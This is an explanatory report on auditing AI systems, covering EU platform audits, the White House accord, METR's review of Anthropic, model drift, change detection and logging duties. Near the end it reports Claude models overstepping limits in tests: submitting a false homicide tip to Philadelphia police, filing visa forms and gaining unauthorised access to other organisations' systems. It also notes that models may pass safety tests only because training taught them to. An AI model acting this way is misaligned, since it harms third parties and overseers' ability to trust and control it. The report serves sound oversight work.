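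On the public evidence, the Commission has mostly enforced the act without relying on these audits, although its regulation on them describes them as "an important tool in the supervision" of large services. KPMG traces the 15 investigations opened by early 2026 to companies' answers to 58 formal requests for information, and Albert could not establish whether FTI's findings influenced the case against X. Officials may well read the audit reports when deciding what to ask a company.

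The Commission's recent findings also concern practical matters that an auditor might miss by checking only whether a procedure exists. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Temu penalises individual shops but not the traders behind them, so a trader who loses one shop can keep selling through another. The Commission also says product test reports often go unchecked. Temu can respond before the Commission decides, as can TikTok, which the European Commission (2026) listed among its November news as preliminarily in breach.

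On December 4 the Commission gave the public six weeks to comment on how the act has worked. The review will cover companies' compliance and the role of outside groups in enforcement, so critics of the audits can ask for changes.

### The argument over accounting firms

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, performed 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) had warned that traditional auditors would standardise the work until little remained of the more ambitious methods researchers had developed. They thought the work might also suffer from subcontracting and tight deadlines.

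The first reports on systemic risk largely fit that prediction. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its process for assessing risks and had matched each risk with some measure to reduce it. The act also requires a new risk assessment before a service launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact". Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies for deciding when a launch needs one. They did not identify a launch that should have had an assessment. Doing so would have required them to decide for themselves what counts as critical, so in practice a platform can largely write the standard its auditor applies.

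The accounting firms' industry group, the European Contact Group, advises auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on matters that the Commission is already investigating. It says the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and cites the legal commentator Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law allows such abstentions. The advice makes sense for a cautious firm, but it leaves the audit without conclusions on matters where the Commission already suspects a breach. A company under investigation can also choose an auditor who follows this advice, as X did.

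There is still a reasonable case for using the Big Four firms. They have enough staff to examine a large platform every year, and established rules on evidence, conflicts of interest and quality review. They are also willing to criticise paying clients, as their many negative opinions on notification show. Replacing them would not guarantee deeper audits. FTI, which is not one of the Big Four, also criticised X largely for missing analysis and documents.

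The problem may lie more in the standard than in the firms. Auditors found many failures where the act sets a definite duty, but gave vague advice where it requires platforms to manage risks in general. The child-safety guidelines partly solve this, because an auditor can compare a site's age checks with the Commission's recommendations. But the guidelines are not binding, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes, and there are no comparable benchmarks for most other systemic risks. The Commission could also ask for direct tests, such as the simulated accounts that Ibrahim and colleagues ran on TikTok, which can reveal problems that a review of procedures would miss.

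### The White House accord

The American plan for the most capable models has even less detail. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the response.

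The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

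The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The standards are also internal, so a company could set itself an easy test and pass it. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. None of the dated commitments requires companies to publish the results. Since the pledges are voluntary, a company that failed its audit would face no legal penalty under the accord, and its own board committee would decide what to do.

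Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to perform an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude its biggest risks from the audit. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from such rules. Her objection is still sound, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

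Cotra (2026) works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify. Better credentials for auditors would not solve these more basic problems. A model may do well on a test of its behaviour because training taught it to pass that test, so an accredited auditor could confirm that a company ran the test but still not know whether the model is safe.

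### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic shows what an outside review can achieve and how much of it may stay hidden. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If models help build their successors, AI capabilities may grow faster than anyone can assess the risks.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project and held some 15 interviews at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic shared training metrics, forecasts and test scores for unreleased models, but could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received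 access to the unreleased models themselves. In the terms used by Casper and colleagues, METR had extensive "outside-the-box" access but not even black-box access to those models.

In November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but called this judgment very uncertain.

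These figures alone are a measurement rather than an audit, because they aren't compared with a standard. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared Anthropic's conduct with the early warning threshold the company had set for itself. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

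METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which let it make a comparison that outsiders could not make from the public version. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

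### What a public reader can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

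Readers can therefore check part of the argument by looking up the scores of released models and seeing how METR's estimate changes under other assumptions, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. From the released models alone, one could still argue for that view. Readers can't test the unreleased models, so they have to trust the scores. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress, and readers can't see some of the evidence behind the 80 percent estimate.

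According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs move faster. That may be true, but outsiders can't test it either. It is also a convenient claim for the company, because any evidence of rapid progress is likely to be useful to a competitor.

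By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the agreement let it veto publication altogether. The three reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had far less confidential material to reveal. As auditors get deeper access, they will probably find more evidence that the company doesn't want to publish.

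Anthropic has since expanded that access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It also said evaluators should own no equity in the company they examine, which partly supplies the definition of independence that Desai found missing from the accord, and named the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, but that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

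Mowshowitz endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full report and question the company about it without making its trade secrets public.

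## How long does an audit result stay true?

An audit result describes one version of a system at the time it was tested. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for a year, on the assumption that a hiring tool will behave much the same at the end of the year as at the start. That assumption is reasonable if the employer runs its own software and doesn't change it, but much less so if the tool sends each CV to a language model run by a company such as OpenAI or Google, which can change the model without asking the employer or the auditor.

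### Version drift and product drift

A deployer requests a model by its identifier, a name such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14". Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two ways the system behind that name can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but serves it differently, for example with a new safety filter or different default settings. In product drift, the provider reassigns the name to a different model or withdraws it.

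Providers acknowledge that the software around a model can change and that the model itself can be replaced. Anthropic tells customers that a model's weights stay fixed under a given name, but that updates to the safety classifiers and other software around it occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and from October 8 automatically sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A hiring tool that requested the old model by name would have kept working, but a different model would have scored the applicants.

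Version drift can be substantial. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Repeating the same audit after a year

Facchini ran the same audit three times over 13 months to test how drift affects its results. Facchini prompted language models to act as experienced venture capitalists, read a description of a startup, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. The founders differed only in name and university. The 36 names suggested a man or a woman from one of six origin groups. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of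 Technology. Each model judged each of the 216 combinations of name and university 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per startup.

In September 2025 Facchini audited four models, from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. A second round in September 2026 covered the same OpenAI model, a newer model from each of the four companies, and one from Anthropic. In October six models each judged six different startups. The three rounds totaled 248,400 calls.

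By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired their original models, and Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. In 2025 it offered elite graduates about €17,000 more than other founders, and a year later about €13,000 more. The gap fell by about a fifth, from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amounts offered. An advantage for founders with French names, which had been 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, disappeared.

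The evidence that the overall pattern changed is stronger than the evidence for any single change. A joint test of all nine effects found a difference that chance would produce about once in 200 tries. But no single change passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 names as the sample instead of the thousands of calls and corrects for testing nine effects. The prompts were identical to the last character, so they didn't cause the change. Five weeks after the second round, GPT-4.1's preference for elite graduates was almost the same, at 0.38.

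### What lasted and what expired

The direction of the bias stayed the same. Models from five providers favoured elite graduates in all 16 runs with the original startup. When Facchini varied the startup in October, the preference was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and startup. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The size of the bias changed between model versions, and in DeepSeek's case its form changed too. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave the elite graduates it funded about €30,000 more than the other founders it funded. Its successor reduced that difference to about €9,000 but funded elite graduates far more often. From Facchini's figures, the impact ratio can be calculated as 0.89 for the old model, which funded about 62.3 percent of elite graduates and 55.5 percent of the others, and 0.63 for the new one, which funded about 90.7 and 57.2 percent.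 If a university degree were a protected characteristic, the old model would pass the four-fifths rule and the new one would fail, although an auditor who looked only at the amounts would think the bias had shrunk.

Even the choice of unit can reverse a finding. The gap fell from about €24,000 in Mistral's old model to €20,000 in its new one. But the new model's amounts varied much less overall, so the gap measured in standard deviations more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51.

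Some models may also change within weeks. Between September and October 2026, the gap for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from €37,000 to about €71,000, under the same name and with the same settings. Facchini repeated each model's run only once, so he can't say whether this was a lasting change or the model's normal variation. Either way, an auditor who tests on a single day may get a result that doesn't hold a few weeks later.

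The study has other limits:

- Facchini did not record which model actually answered in 2025, so OpenAI could have changed how it served GPT-4.1 or replaced the model behind the name.
- For Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, the comparison of old and new models also includes a year of elapsed time.
- Facchini developed the theory about expiring audits after seeing the first two rounds of data.
- The audit covers one invented task, and nobody checked how people perceive the founders' names.

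The preference for elite graduates was large and appeared in every model, which made it useful for Facchini's study. A subtler bias might not persist as well from one model to the next. Facchini doesn't argue that the preference is unfair.

### How much notice do providers give?

Facchini also read the public documents of the five providers and Together AI. No contract guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Companies that promise notice before retiring a model do so in documentation they can edit at any time.

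| Company | Notice promised | What happened to models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still in service |
| Google | None stated for stable models | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Facchini found only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

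OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they promise. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason. OpenAI did give users of GPT-5 the full six months. The case against Mistral is a little weaker because Mistral announced the retirement in February, possibly under an earlier policy than the one Facchini read in late October.

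These promises mostly concern retirement, so a company could keep them and still change how it serves a model without telling anyone. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* rules out "silent updates" to generally available models, but warns that customers who use a general name such as "mistral-medium-latest" may get such updates when the name moves to a newer model. It advises these customers to request a fixed version instead.

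### Yearly audits and audits after a change

A fixed yearly audit is easy to budget for and for a regulator to check, but its date doesn't depend on when the model changes. An employer could publish an audit in January, receive a different model in February and rely on the old result for another eleven months.

Repeating an audit can also take more work than expected. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, reran earlier experiments that used simulated users, including one experiment more than three and a half years old. TikTok's website had changed so much that the replication took about nine person-months. The earlier study had found that following an account influenced the feed most, while the new one found that watching a video did. But the follow button didn't seem to work on TikTok's website, even for ordinary accounts, and a different measurement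 method could produce completely different findings. When auditors have to alter their method, they can't easily tell whether a new result reflects a change in the platform.

Facchini proposes that a change in the model trigger a new audit. Part of this is easy to automate, because OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that a deployer's software can read. Deciding which changes should count is harder. Counting every adjustment to the provider's servers might mean several audits a year for a deployer, while counting only retirements would leave version drift unexamined. Providers would also have to announce changes early enough for an audit. As Facchini understands it, the EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime but sets no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

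Most of the published New York audits used results from real applicants, but a new model also has no such results on the day an employer switches to it. The employer would have to rely on test data, run the old and new models side by side for a while, or use the new model unaudited until enough people had applied.

Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class, since a bias they share persists when one replaces another. Such an audit could show a deployer which biases to look for, but not whether the current model meets a numerical threshold. Alternatively, the deployer can run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines and decide when to update it, but must then pay for the hardware and staff.

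### Continuous checks

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to notice changes. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Their program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the program averages several answers before comparing two periods:

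S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here a₁ is the first token's average in the earlier period, b₁ is its average in the later one, and n is the number of tokens. To test whether S is larger than chance would explain, the program pools the answers from both periods, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a value at least as large as S.

At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with Chauvin and colleagues' method cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the two other methods they tested. In laboratory tests, their method could detect a single step of further training. They then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months, flagging only large and unusual jumps, and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. Almost all the suspected changes involved models with openly published weights, so choosing an open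 model doesn't guarantee stability if another company runs it. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details of the suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

That is 0.86 changes per service per year. If changes came at random and at the same rate for every service, about 58 percent of services would change at least once between yearly audits. The true share is probably lower because some providers change their models much more often than others, but it's still too high for a regulator to assume that a model will stay the same.

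The method has two main weaknesses. First, only 23 percent of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a paper from February 2026, describes an alternative that uses only the model's answers. Second, an auditor can't tell from an alarm what changed or whether the change affects women or older applicants, so Chauvin and colleagues propose using alarms to trigger fuller audits.

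### A version identifier in every response

The provider could also state in every response which version produced it. A deployer that stored this with each decision could later tell which decisions an audit covered. This would take the provider little effort, and OpenAI already does something similar. Its guide *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a "system fingerprint", a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. The code changes when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year, but also when the customer changes the request.

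A model identifier is not enough to show that an audit result still holds. The model name in Claude's responses stayed the same between September and October while its answers changed. The provider also writes the identifier, so an auditor who doubts the provider needs other evidence.

These measures work best together. The identifier and the hourly check use few enough resources to run all the time. A change in either could prompt a small bias test, followed by a full audit if the test results had changed. A yearly audit would still help catch problems that these checks missed.

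### Is the tested system the deployed one?

A provider may show an auditor something other than what users get. If the auditor has a trusted copy of the audited model, the simplest check is to send the same prompts to the copy and to the live service and compare the answers statistically. Chauvin and colleagues define two services as equivalent only if their answers follow the same distribution for every possible prompt. No auditor can try every prompt, so a match supports the provider's claim that the live service runs the audited model but doesn't prove it.

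An auditor can also prepare reference material in advance. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), the auditor first studies trusted copies of known models and sets a threshold for each. Later the auditor tests whether text from the live service fits the model the provider claims to be running, using a secret key that makes the expected result harder for the provider to imitate. The test is meant to catch a provider that, for instance, charges for a three-billion-parameter model but serves one half that size.

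According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing tests either raise false alarms when a provider makes a permitted change or miss models derived from the one it claims to serve, and loosening the threshold doesn't solve both problems. The paper proposes that the provider's claim include a list of permitted configurations. The auditor then tests whether a single configuration on the list could explain all the evidence. The list also shows in advance which changes the provider may make without invalidating the claim.

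Sometimes the auditor doesn't know which model a service runs. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a procedure for identifying it. The auditor narrows the candidates using archived records and the way the service splits text into tokens, then looks for supporting evidence in the service's behaviour. If the evidence is too thin, the auditor reports "cannot attribute".

A provider can offer stronger assurance by attaching a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer. But Chauvin and colleagues report that generating such a proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a busy service. A newer technique needs much less computation but also requires the provider's cooperation.

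Confirming the model's identity doesn't check the rest of the tool. A hiring tool's vendor can keep the same model but change the instructions it sends with each CV, and the employer can change the score needed for an interview. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts only because the full text of every prompt from 2025 was still on file. An auditor of a hiring tool would likewise need to keep the instructions and cutoff scores from the audit and compare them with the ones in use.

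## What makes a log usable as evidence?

An auditor can match a past decision to a particular model and set of instructions only if somebody recorded both at the time, usually in a log. Engineers mostly design logs to help them repair software. But a person disputing a decision has to use them to reconstruct a single case, often months later, and the logs belong to the organisation that made the decision.

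### Following a refused benefit claim

In an invented case, a woman applies for housing benefit, which is open to people earning up to €1,600 a month. Her payslip shows €1,250, but the welfare office's software misreads this as €2,150 and recommends a refusal, which a caseworker confirms. To reconstruct the decision, a reviewer would need at least seven things from the log.

| Field | Entry in the log | What a reviewer can check |
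|---|---|---|
| Time | March 3, 10:42:07 | Which rules and software applied that day |
| Input | Scan of the payslip, and income read as €2,150 | Whether the software had the right facts |
| System version | Eligibility tool 4.2, with the model provider's identifier | Whether an existing audit covers the decision |
| Settings | Income limit €1,600 | Whether the office applied the right rule |
| Output | "Not eligible", confidence 97 percent | What the software recommended |
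| Human action | Caseworker 31 had the file open for 9 seconds, then confirmed | Whether anyone is likely to have looked at the payslip |
| Final effect | Refusal letter 418 sent, no payment | What happened to the claimant |

The scan matters most here because anyone who compares it with the extracted figure will quickly see the mistake. If the office stored only the figure, the log would make the refusal look correct, because €2,150 is over the limit. The nine seconds don't prove that the caseworker ignored the payslip, since she might have read it earlier in another window, but the office would have to explain them.

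The log has to contain the output itself. Storing only the input and the version isn't enough to rerun the software later if the provider has retired the model by then, as Facchini found. If the tool uses a language model, the output may include written reasons for the refusal, but a model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer. A reviewer should check those reasons against the payslip like any other claim.

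### Tests of evidence

A log with all seven fields can still be poor evidence if it omits decisions. Omissions are hard to detect from the log alone, so a reviewer compares it with a record that someone else keeps. If the post room sent 1,000 refusal letters in March and the log contains 994 refusals, six decisions are missing. Gaps in serial numbers can also reveal omissions, provided the software assigns each number before anything can go wrong.

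An entry is accurate at capture if it matched the event when the software wrote it. The entry "income read as €2,150" is accurate because the software did read that figure, even though the figure is wrong. The claimant needs this record to show the mistake. Clock errors are a common cause of inaccurate entries. If the office's server runs four minutes ahead of the model provider's, the combined logs will show the answer arriving before the question.

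Integrity means that nobody has changed the log since it was recorded, and retention means that it still exists. How long the office should keep it depends on how long disputes take. If the office deletes its logs after six months and the claimant's appeal reaches a tribunal in the eighth month, she has lost her best evidence.

The claimant also needs access to the records. EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, so she should be able to get her scan and the figure taken from it, though the tool's settings may be harder to get. She then has to understand what she receives. An entry like "R-07, 0.97, ov=0" might mean that the software recommended refusal with 97 percent confidence and nobody overrode it. Only someone with the codebook the office used in March can tell, so the office has to keep the codebook too.

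### A hash chain with three entries

Engineers have better tools for integrity than for the other tests. A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint, and almost any change to the data produces a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint also depends on all earlier entries.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are far too laborious to work by hand. A toy version shows the principle:

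new fingerprint = remainder of (previous fingerprint + entry)² ÷ 997

The chain starts from zero and protects three numbers in the benefit claim. After the claimant complains, someone at the office changes the caseworker's review time from 9 seconds to 540 to make it look like a nine-minute review.

| Entry | Number logged | Calculation | Fingerprint | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
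| 1. Income read, in euros | 2,150 | (0 + 2,150)² ÷ 997 | 408 | 408 |
| 2. Seconds the file was open | 9 | (408 + 9)² ÷ 997 | 411 | 407 |
| 3. Number of the refusal letter | 418 | (411 + 418)² ÷ 997 | 308 | 671 |

An inspector who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 407 but finds 411 in the log. The editor could replace the 411, but then the third fingerprint would no longer fit. If the editor replaced that too, the altered chain would be consistent, so an outsider has to hold a copy of the last fingerprint. The office could print "308" on the refusal letter or send each day's last fingerprint to a regulator. The copy also reveals whether anyone has cut entries off the end, since the first two entries would still fit together without the third.

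The toy function is easy to cheat. If the editor had written 172 seconds instead of 540, the second fingerprint would still be 411 and nobody would notice. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two inputs that share one.

A hash chain can show whether the office rewrote its records after the complaint, but not whether those records were accurate or complete to begin with. The first entry misstates the claimant's income, and the chain preserves the error. If she phoned on March 4 to correct the figure and the phone system logged nothing, the three entries would still pass every check. Disputes about what the software recorded on March 3, or failed to record, need other evidence, such as the payslip or her phone bill.

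### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

Software that public authorities use to decide on benefits is high-risk under the AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records should help people spot risks, follow a system's performance after it goes on sale, and monitor it in use.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that search a crowd for a wanted person. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for a benefit tool, so it's unclear whether the office would have to log the payslip scan or the nine seconds.

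Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. Both apply only to logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates, but Article 26 doesn't set how often anyone must read the logs. None of the three articles requires a hash chain or any equivalent.

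The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties but did not change the wording of the three articles. Many guides still give the old start date of August 2, 2026.

| Kind of high-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as benefits and hiring | From December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |
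| Systems on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 at the latest |
| Machinery, including many robots | Through separate machinery rules, due to apply by August 2, 2028 |

A welfare office that installed its tool in 2026 and never substantially changed it could therefore wait until August 2030 to comply. A private employer with an equally old hiring tool might never have to. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same design. AI products change so often that few will stay exempt for decades, but a vendor could argue that a new model behind an old product isn't a change of "design". The Commission can also limit requirements, including those on logs, where other product laws already give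 equal protection, and it is due to specify those cases by August 2027.

The regulation gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, a new power to order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess its compliance. A company that ignores the order can face a fine. The order stops the company from deleting logs after six months while an investigation is under way, but it can't bring back logs already deleted. The power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority would usually be responsible for the welfare office's tool.

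Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details that the articles omit. A provider that follows a European standard listed by the Commission is legally presumed to comply. The international bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which reached the draft stage in 2025. But EU legislators cited the slow preparation of standards in general as one reason for the postponement, and the July regulation requires the Commission to request the necessary ones "without undue delay". The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by September 2, 2027, three months before the first logging duties apply. Until the Commission lists a logging standard, providers must decide for themselves what a sufficient log contains.

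### Agents that work across several companies

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as opening web pages and submitting forms. Suppose the claimant asks an agent to apply for her. It fetches the payslip from her employer's payroll service and sends it to the welfare office, whose tool passes it to a model on another company's servers. If her income is wrongly recorded as €2,150, the mistake could have happened at any of these organisations. Each logs only its own part, so nobody has the whole record.

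The separate logs can be joined if every service passes on the same identifier with the request. The World Wide Web Consortium has published a standard format for this, called Trace Context. If one service drops the identifier, the logs after that point can't be joined to the earlier ones. Signed receipts would also help. If the welfare office returned a signed fingerprint of the document it received, neither the office nor the agent's maker could later give a different account of what the agent sent.

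The companies also have to let each other, or an investigator, see the logs. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its models, tools and services that specify the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. The July regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty doesn't cover free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, and it doesn't entitle the claimant to a combined record. A website that an agent visits isn't a supplier, so its owner would have no agreement to rely on.

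### The false tip in Philadelphia

After an Anthropic test in July 2026, the company held one half of the record and a police department that didn't know about the test held the other. According to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to say it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer.

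Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company's explanation is that Claude appeared only to be producing example content for its task.

The police learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them, 81 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms that the notification came on October 7. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

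Anthropic's report quotes the tip and describes the model's instructions, so the company evidently had the input and output on file. The police had the stored tip and an email in a spam folder. The model left the name and contact fields blank, so an officer who opened the tip would have found nothing in those fields to connect it with Anthropic. This was a better record of an automated action than many rejected job applicants could hope to get, but it was no use for most of those 81 days because nobody read it.

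Novaknown, a small news site, reports that Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving "lower-risk" ones until last. It reportedly found the tip on September 28, which would mean it went unnoticed for 72 days and the police learned of it nine days later. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it had completed its technical review. Starting with the riskiest tests was sensible, but the company had to classify tests as lower-risk before it knew what had happened in them.

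The delay may have allowed further submissions. Press reports cited by Novaknown describe 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August. None went through. If someone had read the July transcript within a week, Anthropic might have acted before August to stop its models from submitting forms. It wouldn't have needed to read every transcript, because a program that alerted staff whenever a model submitted a form to a government website would probably have caught the tip on the night it was sent.

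Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of such cases as minimal, and explains that it withholds some detail, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems. That is a fair reason, but readers see only the excerpts the company chose. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

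### Volume and cost

The usual objection to reading logs promptly is that there are too many of them, and Anthropic's searches support it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant files, and the agent missed some. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and those transcripts led to the fourth case.

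The fourth case dated from January, more than six months earlier, so a company that deleted its logs as soon as the AI Act's minimum retention period ended might have had no logs of it left.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Reading those at one minute each would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work, so Claude read them instead. Claude found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

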